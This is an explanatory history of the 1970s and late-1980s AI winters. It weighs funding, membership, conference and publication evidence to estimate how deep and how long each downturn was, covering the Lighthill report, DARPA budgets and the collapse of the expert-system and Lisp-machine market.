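# How long and how deep were the AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s?

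## What is an AI winter, and how can its length and depth be measured?

An AI winter is a lasting fall in funding for, and interest in, artificial intelligence (AI) after a period of high expectations. Histories of the field, which began in the mid-1950s, usually name two. The first conventionally runs from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to 1993. The names refer to these periods and do not imply that the field shrank, which is disputed for the 1970s.

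### The 1984 panel

The best-known early use of the term comes from a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). AI was booming, and Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened the panel by asking the audience to imagine the worst that could happen within five years. In his scenario, Strategic Computing, the AI programme of the US defense research agency DARPA, would collapse because its self-driving vehicles did not work. Japan's "fifth generation" computer project would lead nowhere, every start-up would fail, and the large companies would lose interest. Money for anything connected with AI would dry up, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people already called this condition the "AI Winter". The phrase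 played on "nuclear winter", the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war, as the historian Thomas Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024).

Drew McDermott thought neither this scenario nor a milder one very likely. The other speakers disagreed about how a collapse might happen. Roger Schank of Yale worried that big companies had staffed their AI groups with people who had done little more than read a book on the subject. He feared that disappointed executives would complain to the top of the Defense Department, and that research money would then disappear too. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointed customers would walk away, and expected them to become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA foresaw a shake-out among companies but steady or rising government money. Company spending, public grants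 and outsiders' opinion of the field can fall independently, and even in 1984 it was unclear which of them would fall in a winter.

### When the winters began and ended

The encyclopedia entry *AI winter*, archived in 2014, gives the conventional dates of 1974–80 and 1987–93. (It also credits the 1984 warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, but Minsky was not on the panel.) In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh argues that the first winter did not happen and traces its dates more to online summaries than to scholarly history.

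Scholarly histories disagree on the dates of the first AI winter. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, compared several. Some date its start to about 1973, when DARPA funding fell and the Lighthill report, a sceptical British review of the field, appeared. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig places a "dose of reality" in 1966–1973, before the usual start date. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", a period that includes nearly all of the first winter as usually dated.

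Sources largely agree on when the second winter started but not on when it ended. The 2014 entry dates the end to 1993, and later versions of the same entry date it to 2000. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts it in the mid-1990s, while Haigh writes of a two-decade slump. The dates differ partly because "end" can mean either the low point or the later return to the old peak. The 2014 entry describes expert systems, the main AI product of the 1980s, as nearing bottom in 1993, whereas Haigh measures how long AI took to regain its old prominence.

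### Who paid, and for what

According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA (called ARPA until the early 1970s) provided most US funding for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. In the 1960s it gave most of its AI money to MIT and Stanford, without formal competitive review. Haigh argues in *Communications of the ACM* that this made AI unusually vulnerable to a change in one agency's priorities, because a few laboratories did most of the early work, needed large and expensive computers, and had no product that might have attracted other sponsors.

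AI had more funders by the 1980s. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years, and it committed about 60% of the funds to industry. Japan, Britain and the European Community ran their own programmes. Companies also invested around $1 billion in 1985, according to estimates Senator cites.

The companies wanted expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and went back to the specialist. The rules were separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that applied them, so a company could buy an engine without rules (a "shell") and add its own. The standard example was XCON, which John McDermott designed to turn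 customers' orders for DEC computers into manufacturing configurations. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC credited XCON and a related system with saving more than $40 million a year.

Programmers wrote many of these systems in Lisp, the main AI programming language of the time. Several firms sold Lisp machines, which were costly workstations with processors built to run Lisp. Unlike makers of general-purpose workstations, makers of Lisp machines depended on demand for AI.

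### Drawdown and recovery time

Two numbers describe a fall. The drawdown is the fall from a peak to the following low point, as a percentage of the peak. The recovery time is the number of years from the peak until the measure regains it. Take an invented society with these membership figures:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 800 | 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 600 | 750 | 900 | 1,050 |

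Membership peaks at 1,000 in year 2 and reaches its low of 600 in year 5. The drawdown is (1,000 − 600) ÷ 1,000, or 40%. Membership passes the old peak in year 8, so the recovery time, counted from the peak, is six years, although the decline lasted three. After a 40% fall, membership has to grow by 67% to return to its peak.

These definitions have limits. If the records stop in year 6, we know only that recovery took more than four years. A society whose membership growth slows from 20% a year to 1% has no drawdown, even if its newest members cannot find jobs.

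Budgets first need to be adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by roughly two thirds from 1974 to 1980, so a laboratory whose grant stayed at $1 million could buy in 1980 only what about $600,000 had bought in 1974 (1 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 0.60). That is a 40% drawdown that doesn't appear in the unadjusted figures. To keep its purchasing power, the grant had to grow by nearly 9% a year. The adjustment is smaller for the second winter because prices rose by only about a quarter from 1987 to 1993, which reduced the value of a flat budget by about a fifth. Consumer prices are only a rough guide to a laboratory's costs, since salaries and computer prices changed at different rates, but adjusting by them is still more accurate than using unadjusted dollars.

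### What to count

No single series covers both winters, and the available ones capture different things.

| Measure | What it captures | How fast it reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and their sales | Commercial demand and investors' confidence | Fast |
| Research budgets | What funders will pay for | Fairly fast, though running contracts delay a cut |
| Conference attendance | Active researchers, plus exhibitors and newcomers in a boom | Fairly fast |
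| Society membership | Breadth of interest, including people who do no AI research | Slowly, since staying a member costs little |
| Papers | Research output | Slowly, since papers report work already done |
| Doctorates | Choices that students and funders made years earlier | Very slowly |
| Mentions in print | How much people write about AI, for or against | Slowly where the texts are books |

Business reacted faster than universities when the 1980s boom ended. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Haigh reports that investors stopped backing start-ups and sales slumped, but found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left for other areas in large numbers. Grants did become harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers. Doctorates lag furthest because they take years to complete. Schank told the 1984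 panel that a PhD in the Yale laboratory had come to take five or six years, so a student who started at the height of the boom would have graduated around 1990, well into the second winter.

Each measure can also create a false impression of a fall or hide a real one. Budget totals, for example, depend on what counts as AI. In figures that the National Research Council reproduces, US federal funding for AI research fell from $165 million in 1987 to $159 million in 1988 excluding the Strategic Computing programme, but rose from $257 million to $274 million including it.

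The two main conferences of the 1980s were AAAI and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). AAAI held no meeting in 1981 or 1985 because IJCAI came to North America in those years. Attendance at AAAI alone would therefore drop to zero twice during a boom, so a usable attendance series has to combine both conferences. Membership figures have a similar problem. For the 1970s, the natural choice is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the AAAI association, which dates from 1979, gradually replaced SIGART as the centre of the field. A later fall in SIGART's membership could just mean that people had moved to AAAI.

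Patent counts are a poor guide to the mood of the field. The National Research Council counted about 100 AI-related US patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, an increase that continued through the second winter. Changes in the rules on patenting algorithms explain some of the increase, but AI techniques were also spreading into ordinary products without buyers hearing the term "AI".

### Work under other names

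Relabelling is the most serious difficulty in measuring a winter. When the term "artificial intelligence" falls out of favour, people continue the same work under other names, so any count that relies on the term shows a decline.

The relabelling of AI work started before the bust. In 1984 an audience member from a Fortune 50 company told the panel that its small AI group was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI". A 1989 DARPA plan to extend Strategic Computing replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" among the programme's goals, according to *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* (Galanos, 2023), which draws on the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. Roland and Shiman interpret this as a change of outlook as well as wording. In the 1990s companies kept automating procedures with coded rules, and vendors sold the same basic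 idea as "business logic".

Other researchers had never called their work AI. IBM's speech-recognition group did not think of its research as AI, although DARPA had classed its own speech programme of the 1970s that way. Researchers on neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie most of today's AI, avoided the term after a long quarrel with the mainstream and published in their own journals. A count that leaves out neural-network researchers in 1990 but includes them now will exaggerate the rebound.

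The label can also distort the peak. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University complained on the 1984 panel that people thought they were doing AI whenever they wrote a program in Lisp. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 members in the invented society were people like this, and that all of them had left by year 5. Membership among the others then fell from 800 to 600, a drawdown of 25%, compared with 40% in the raw figures.

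The falls are still real. If researchers must hide a project's name to keep its grant, AI has lost standing with funders, and a loss of interest in AI is part of what "winter" means. Mentions in print are decent evidence of that loss but weak evidence of how much research was going on.

### A few famous laboratories

Another mistake is to assume that the best-known laboratories were typical of the field. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that people from MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their troubles shaped the collective memory. At the 1977 IJCAI, which drew nearly 1,000 registrants, founders of the three laboratories and their former students gave six of the nine invited papers. Those laboratories also depended most on DARPA, so any cut would have affected them first. Many other universities had never had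 a large DARPA contract to lose.

How severe a winter appears can depend on whether we measure funding or the number of people in the field. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, so a cut in its AI spending could lower the world total while affecting only a small share of researchers. A headcount would barely change. It would also miss real damage, because a researcher who has lost a grant, and the assistants and computer time it funded, is still counted.

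## Did AI research shrink in the 1970s?

The case for a first AI winter rests on two developments. In 1973 a sceptical report turned Britain's main research funder against a large part of the field. In the United States, the Defense Department began to demand military uses from research it had long funded without that condition. Nobody disputes either development, only how much money and how many people AI lost as a result.

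### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council was the main funder of scientific research in British universities. According to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, its head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to help him decide on requests for AI money. Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluid flow, and had no background in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he offered only a lay person's view of the field after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

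The council may not have been neutral when it asked Lighthill for the report. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that it wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions worries about cost. Agar also traces the criticism to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he may not have needed much guidance. If Haigh is right about the motive, the report was mainly a verdict on one expensive laboratory, which makes it weaker evidence that British scientists in general had lost faith in AI.

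Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, in which machines replace people for specific industrial or military purposes. Category C used computers to study the brain and behaviour. Category B was the "bridge" between the two and consisted mostly of building robots. *Artificial Intelligence* reports a widespread feeling that the bridge had been even more disappointing than the rest, in both its results and its justification. Lighthill saw real gains in factory automation and in the use of computers in psychology and neurology, but he opposed funding a general science of machine intelligence to unite them. Researchers who could present their projects as automation or psychology therefore had some chance of keeping their grants, so the amount of British research labelled "AI" may have fallen more than the research itself.

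The council printed the report with several replies, including one by Michie, in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. It is much less clear how funding changed afterwards. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government relied on the report when it decided to end AI support in all but two universities. The claim doesn't include a sum of money, and the number of universities doesn't show how much funding was lost. The loss was small if the two remaining universities already held most of the grants, but otherwise it could have been most of the national budget. Neither Haigh nor the National Research Council gives British grant totals for the years before and after 1973, so there is no way to calculate the decline.

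The length of the British slump is easier to estimate. The online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade and places the next major activity in 1982. Russell and Norvig, in a textbook that Muehlhauser also quotes, credit the Alvey report, a 1982 British government review, with restoring the funding.

### The Mansfield Amendment

American accounts of the squeeze usually include the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from spending one year's funds on research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Haigh dates it to 1973, and the National Research Council to 1969. The 1969 date is correct, because the amendment is section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which became law on 19 November.

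Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, complained that the Defense Department had spent $400 million in a year on research unrelated to its mission. According to Physics Today, defense officials replied that the $400 million was their total for relatively basic research, much of which was relevant to military needs.

The strict rule lasted less than a year. In *Public Law 91-441* (1970), dated 7 October, Congress asked only for a "potential relationship" to a military function, and let the Secretary of Defense judge whether a project had one. Congress also recommended in the act that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, provide a larger share of government support for basic research. The looser wording became permanent law, according to a note in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020). Congress had relaxed the original amendment more than three years before the usual start date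 of the first winter.

The law probably had almost no direct effect on AI. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the first round of reviews in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. The army, navy and air force had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. Of these, 220 involved fiscal year 1970 money, totalling $8.8 million, or about 2% of the $379 million available. The navy gave up a 14-year study of tooth decay, and the air force decided to cancel 26 projects in nuclear physics. ARPA, which paid for most American AI, disqualified none of its projects. The GAO thought that ARPA had interpreted the law more broadly than the three services had, and questioned several of its behavioural-science projects, including one that spent nearly $9.6 million on computer tools.

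The amendment mattered more as a warning. Some programme managers expected only to have to rewrite their project descriptions, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right. But it also concludes that the amendment, and the political mood behind it, led funders to expect results sooner. That pressure could harm open-ended AI research even if it ended no projects.

### What happened to DARPA's AI budget

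Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, made AI a formal programme with its own budget line. The office now had to justify AI spending in its own right to the Defense Department, the administration and Congress, so researchers had to supply interim reports and more tangible results.

The Lighthill report may have added to the pressure. The Defense Department set up a panel, the American Study Group, which included some of the field's leading researchers, to assess DARPA's AI programme. According to one historical study cited by the National Research Council, the two reviews led DARPA to move money from robotics towards research with a defined military purpose. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had committed heavily to robots, was among the institutions that lost funding. But Saul Amarel, who later headed DARPA's computing office, maintained that the Lighthill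 report "didn't affect this country".

George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA, directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He managed the agency more formally and put more emphasis on applications. One programme manager described "tremendous pressure" in the 1970s to produce work that looked close to practical use. When J.C.R. Licklider started the agency's computing office in the early 1960s, he was free to run it as he chose. He returned to run it in 1974 and found it had changed. After he left, the agency struggled to find a successor.

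The clearest American cut was to speech research. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He planned to fund a second five years after that. Roberts wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers proposed 1,000 words from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room. At the end of the first five years, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. However, nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers considered the programme a failure, and the agency ended it without funding the second five years.

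According to the National Research Council, DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. Its funding in this one area nearly stopped for about eight years. The $3 million involved was about an eighth of the computing office's entire budget in 1970. Research continued elsewhere, notably at IBM, which James and Janet Baker joined in 1975 after working on speech at Carnegie Mellon. They later founded a successful speech-recognition company.

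It is hard to tell whether other AI spending made up for the loss. The computing office's total budget rose from $9 million in 1962 to $23 million in 1970, but the total is a poor measure of AI spending. Applied work accounted for most of the growth after 1971, and two large hardware projects, the ILLIAC IV supercomputer and the ARPANET (a forerunner of the internet), took a significant share of the budget in 1972. Budgets for basic research fell during the 1970s. According to the National Research Council, Defense Department funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975. This is the best budget evidence for an American winter, although it covers far more than AI.

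The National Research Council reports that DARPA's payments for AI research at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much". This fits poorly with the usual account that these laboratories suffered most. But the council gives no amounts, and its remark concerns changes that began under Roberts, so it is unclear how far into the 1970s it applies. A grant that stayed level in dollars would also have lost much of its value to inflation. The council's yearly tables of federal AI spending start only in 1984, and no continuous series for DARPA's AI spending in the 1970s seems to have been published. Muehlhauser noted that histories of AI often contain funding details but did not compile them.

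### Haigh's count of people

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues against a first winter, starting with the number of people in the field. SIGART, the ACM's AI interest group, had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, when the winter should have been near its worst, it had 3,500. Membership grew by about 23% a year over those five years, up from roughly 19% a year over the previous four, so by this measure the field did not shrink.

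A general boom in computing cannot explain the increase, because the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, or under 5% a year. The same figures imply that at most about one in forty ACM members belonged to SIGART in 1969, compared with one in eleven by 1978.

AI was also becoming an ordinary university subject. Haigh notes in *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand* that publishers brought out seven AI textbooks between 1971 and 1977, though all eight authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became more common in books. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the 1977 IJCAI, which is consistent with a growing field, but a single year's attendance cannot show a trend.

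Nilsson, who counts most of these years as "boomtimes", reached a similar view by looking at funding. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report made basic AI research harder to pursue, but adds that the promise of applications "sustained overall funding levels from both government and industry". Nilsson saw the cuts firsthand at SRI, where he worked in those years. Still, the passage contains no figures, and overall funding could have held up even if a large share of it moved from basic research to expert systems.

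Haigh's membership figures have a different weakness, because they measure interest and not money. The SIGART Bulletin once divided American AI research into a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and a diffuse set of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Anyone in the last group could join SIGART cheaply. If the leading laboratories had, hypothetically, 400 members between them and lost half, SIGART would have had 3,500 members in 1978 instead of 3,700, and membership would still have risen steeply. The figures rule out a general loss of interest in AI, but not serious damage at a few sites.

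Memoirs over-represent the laboratories that lost most, but not all of them describe a collapse. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, visited the MIT AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found the field in "explosive growth". When he joined the laboratory a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. Hillis's account, which Muehlhauser takes from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, describes disappointment with the research but does not mention a shortage of money.

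Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Haigh expected counts of researchers, students on AI courses, conference attendance and publications to all show steady professional growth, but presented data only on SIGART membership and mentions in books, as a first step. Counting AI papers from the 1970s would be a stricter test, because writing a paper takes more time and money than joining a society.

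### Britain, the DARPA laboratories and the wider field

The case for an AI winter in the 1970s is strongest for Britain, where one council provided most of the money and one laboratory dominated the field, so a single decision could do great damage. The slump seems to have lasted about nine years, but its depth is unknown. Haigh's main series, which counts SIGART members, is of little help here because SIGART belonged to an American society and its membership could keep rising whatever happened in Edinburgh.

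The evidence suggests that the leading American laboratories faced harsher funding terms and some painful local losses more than a general collapse. SRI's robotics work and the speech contractors lost funding that others kept. DARPA also supported a second tier of AI research at nine other universities, according to the National Research Council, but nobody has published what happened to those grants. Military interest in AI was strong soon after the supposed winter. War on the Rocks reports that in 1981 the Defense Science Board, a panel of civilian advisers, ranked AI second on a list of technologies. That ranking is consistent with either a quick recovery or no winter at all.

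The number of people in the field almost certainly did not fall. Total funding may have held up too, though the evidence for that is largely Nilsson's account. The deepest cuts to particular lines of work came before 1974. The US government cancelled its machine-translation projects after a critical report in 1966, and funding for neural networks almost disappeared after a 1969 book showed the limits of simple networks.

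Expectations and prestige did fall. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% already thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away, and Muehlhauser found that few experts seemed to discuss it as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. AI researchers were prominent among the early winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. But Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that after Allen Newell and Herbert Simon shared the award in 1975, the field had no other winner for 19 years, while theoretical computer scientists won nine awards.

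## How far did AI fall after its 1980s peak, and how long did recovery take?

The second winter is much better documented than the first. AI lost money, customers, conference-goers and prestige, but the losses varied greatly in size and length. DARPA's AI budget fell by about a third and had partly recovered four years after its peak, while conference attendance took about 25 years to regain its old level.

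| Measure | Peak | Low point | Drawdown | Recovery time | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA budget for AI and robotics | $47 million (1987) | Under $31 million (1989) | At least 34% | Unknown; partial by 1991 | Fair: internal plans, not final spending |
| DARPA budget for expert systems | $5.2 million (1988) | $3 million (1990) | 42% | Unknown | Fair: the low point is a forecast from 1988 |
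| Staff at Symbolics, a maker of Lisp machines | Over 1,000 (before 1988) | Just over 400 (1988) | About 60% | No recovery known | Fair: one company, secondhand account of a news report |
| Number of AI companies | Unknown | Unknown; over 300 reportedly gone by the end of 1993 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: no total to compare with |
| Attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | About 1999 | Unknown, but sharp | About 25 years | Fair: dates without attendance numbers |
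| Mentions of AI in English-language books | 1980s | 2010 or later | More than two thirds | More than 20 years | Good for use of the term, poor for research activity |

The budget figures are not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 9% from 1987 to 1989, so the first drawdown was closer to 40% in real terms. The same adjustment raises the drawdown for expert systems to about 48%.

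### DARPA's cuts

Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, give the fullest account of DARPA's computing budgets in these years. DARPA commissioned their history and later withdrew its support. They saw more of the agency's records than an outsider could have, but not all of them.

DARPA's computing budget shrank before the agency turned against AI. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required across-the-board cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Between January and July 1986 the budget of DARPA's computing offices fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million, or 31%. AI research within the Strategic Computing programme fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and rose to $22.9 million the next year, while the programme's work on new computer designs lost more than a third of its funding.

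The cuts aimed at AI came under Jacob Schwartz, a New York University computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He thought AI was possible in principle but lacked the necessary ideas, which a crash programme could not produce. In an encyclopedia article that year, he argued that expert systems owed their success to clever programming for narrow tasks, not to any general principle. He also thought DARPA's budget was too small compared with industry's to push technology in a direction it was not already going. He wanted to fund the areas where progress was fastest, which in the late 1980s meant parallel computers, machines with many processors working at once.

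On an early trip to the West Coast, Schwartz gave each contractor fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding. The office's combined AI and robotics budget fell from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989. Within that total, basic AI research fell by $13 million in one year, to $21.8 million. Funding for expert systems had risen from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988. Schwartz cut it to $3 million for 1990, which was 42% below the peak but only 17% below the 1986 level.

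All these numbers come from internal reviews. Roland and Shiman warn that the AI and robotics totals are projections and that final spending is unknown. The $3 million figure for 1990 is the least reliable because it dates from August 1988 and later managers were more supportive of AI.

The cuts were also small on a national scale. Funding for AI and robotics fell by $16 million between 1987 and 1989, about 6% of the $257 million that the National Research Council counted for federal AI research in 1987, including Strategic Computing. Strategic Computing's funding grew from $102.3 million in 1987 to a peak of $132 million in 1988 (only $115 million according to DARPA's annual report), then fell below $100 million by 1990. Much of the programme's money went to chips and parallel computers, which helps to explain why the federal total including Strategic Computing rose in 1988 although Schwartz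 was cutting AI.

Schwartz increased funding for some AI work, including speech recognition, which was making progress on standard tests, and NavLab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle. He also started programmes in neural networks and machine learning. By late 1989 a speech system called Sphinx could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to normal speaking speed. The largest gains went to high-performance computing, which DARPA developed increasingly for scientific and engineering calculations. For fiscal year 1992 the White House requested $638 million for high-performance computing across the government. This was $149 million more than the year before, an increase about three times the size of DARPA's AI and robotics budget at its peak.

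The worst of DARPA's AI funding cuts were fairly short-lived. Craig Fields, a senior official who had pressed Schwartz for even deeper cuts, later restored much of the money for basic AI research for 1991. Barry Boehm, who took over the computing office in November 1989, was sceptical at first but came to believe that the field depended on DARPA's support, and he also restored funding. It is unclear whether the AI and robotics total ever returned to $47 million. DARPA did not revive the original goal of machine intelligence, and Strategic Computing ended almost unnoticed on 30 June 1993.

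### The collapse of the AI market

Lisp machines lost their market because, by the late 1980s, general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo cost less, ran most AI programs well enough and could do other jobs too. Some customers no longer wanted Lisp at all. General Motors had invested in Teknowledge, which sold software for building expert systems. According to Roland and Shiman, GM insisted that its own expert systems be written in C, a more widely used language.

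Symbolics went from expansion to layoffs in less than two and a half years. In January 1986 it signed a $23 million lease on 228,000 square feet of space in Chatsworth, California, to replace the 95,000 it already occupied there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chatsworth Firm Signs Lease for $23 Million* (1986). By 1988 it was laying off 225 of its 640 workers, which left just over 400 at a company that had once employed more than 1,000. It had lost $24.8 million in nine months on revenue of $65.2 million, and its competitors included Sun and Apollo. The 1988 details come from another Los Angeles Times report, summarised in KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, a chapter in an online history of AI.

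Even so, Symbolics survived past the conventional end of the winter. In June 1996 it filed a report with the US securities regulator about an acquisition or disposal of assets (Symbolics, 1996). An online archive labels this report as the company's bankruptcy.

Expert systems ran into a different problem, the work of keeping their rules up to date. XCON, DEC's program for configuring computer orders, had grown from 480 rules to more than 6,200 by 1988. The rules drew on a database of about 20,000 parts, according to a study that KubeDojo cites. About half the rules were likely to change each year, or roughly 60 a week. These changes were hard to make safely because XCON had to settle some parts of an order before others, and programmers struggled to keep the rules firing in the right sequence. When one rule served several situations, changing it could also obscure its original purpose.

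Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules. At a generous $150,000 each, they would have cost less than $9 million a year, which DEC could afford if the systems really saved $40 million a year. Few other companies could sustain such an investment. They had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists, but maintaining the systems required AI specialists, whose wages had risen because of a shortage.

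Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. University and industrial laboratories then built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close university ties sold the results. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. Ambitious claims and academic founders were therefore not enough to make a technology fail. Upkeep better explains the difference, because it made expert systems more expensive the more a customer relied on them.

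It is much harder to say how many companies failed. By one often repeated count, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been bought by the end of 1993. Writers usually credit this count to *The Brain Makers*, Harvey Newquist's 1994 history of the AI business. It can't be converted into a failure rate because there seems to be no reliable figure for how many AI companies existed. Three hundred would be three quarters of 400 companies but less than a third of 1,000. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-system company in 1983, recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week, or about 50 a year, but that is a loose impression of one part of the industry.

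The count also mixes failures with takeovers. Teknowledge merged with another company in 1989 and dropped off the stock market in 1993 for lack of trading, but it stayed in business, as did its rival IntelliCorp. DARPA had paid both to develop a general-purpose tool for building expert systems, and neither succeeded. They survived by going back to consulting and custom software, while most start-ups of their generation disappeared. Some demand clearly remained. Roland and Shiman quote a US Department of Commerce estimate of about $900 million for the world market for AI systems in 1994.

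### Conference attendance

Conference attendance should show how many people stayed in the field, but there is little published evidence on it. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from a 1986 peak, reached its low around 1999 and fully recovered by the early 2010s. The column gives no attendance numbers, so the size of the drop is unknown.

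Conference attendance could have peaked in any year from 1985 to 1987, depending on which meetings one counts. Reports of the 1986 AAAI meeting give either 5,100 or 5,400 participants, and the figure for 1987 is just under 5,100. A figure of more than 5,500 also circulates for an AAAI meeting in 1985, but AAAI did not meet that year, so the figure probably belongs to IJCAI. If so, the 1985 IJCAI drew more people than AAAI did in 1986. The combined total for 1987 was probably higher still, because both conferences met that year. The exact peak year makes little difference to a recovery time of about 25 years, but attendance had apparently not yet collapsed in 1987, the conventional first year of the winter.

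Many of the people who later stopped attending AAAI conferences were probably not researchers. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the expert-system boom raised attendance and brought the association substantial income. The boom also fuelled the trade shows at its conferences. Once companies lost interest, attendance could fall a long way without any researcher leaving the field.

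Comparing the recovery with the 1980s peak is not like-for-like either, because by the early 2010s the field had spread from AAAI and IJCAI to about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision. AAAI and IJCAI alone must have taken at least as long to regain their peak.

### Mentions in print and prestige

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh tracks mentions of AI in print using Google's Ngram Viewer, which measures how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English texts. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose sharply in the 1980s and fell steeply in the 1990s. By 2010 they were at less than a third of their peak and still falling. "Expert systems" was just as common a phrase in the late 1980s, and it fell out of use even faster.

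Attendance was therefore close to its old peak while mentions of AI were still declining. The gap probably arose largely because neural-network researchers were still promoting their work as machine learning or deep learning rather than AI.

Other signs of prestige also recovered slowly. *Whither AI* (Grosz, 2005) describes continuing concern about an AI winter in 1993–95, when it is conventionally said to have ended. Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy, won the Turing Award in 1994, but no one in the field won it from 1995 to 2010. Awards often honour work done decades earlier, so the gap reflects AI's standing among computer scientists more than the research of those years.

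Counts of AI papers would measure research activity better, but Haigh gives none for the United States or Britain. He reports that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The decline may have been largely American and British, and English-language histories have paid little attention to other countries.

### Teaching and research during the winter

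AI became a more regular part of computer science degrees while the market for it was collapsing. The ACM's 1968 model curriculum recommended an AI course only for master's students and undergraduates specialising in theory. The 1991 version, which the ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society, listed AI and robotics among ten subjects for all students. It set aside nine lecture hours for them, the same as for databases.

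The military also kept using AI. In 1990 it used DART, a DARPA-funded expert system for organising transport, to plan the move of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf, according to Roland and Shiman.

Some of the most important research of the period replaced handwritten rules with probabilities. In 1988 Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, published a book on Bayesian networks, which connect beliefs to observations and update the probability of each belief as new data arrive. Earlier AI programs had mostly treated statements as true or false. Some expert systems attached a level of confidence to their conclusions but calculated it from arbitrary rules. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, recalls that leading AI researchers adopted the probabilistic approach within a few years.

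Language research changed in a similar way. IBM's speech group had computers use large collections of text to learn which words were likely to follow one another, then used those probabilities to guess what a speaker had said. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by about 1992 statistical methods of analysing sentences had displaced handwritten rules in mainstream language research. Statistical programs were also easier to maintain than expert systems, because researchers could retrain them on new text instead of rewriting their rules. By the end of the 1990s, when conference attendance was near its lowest, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech.

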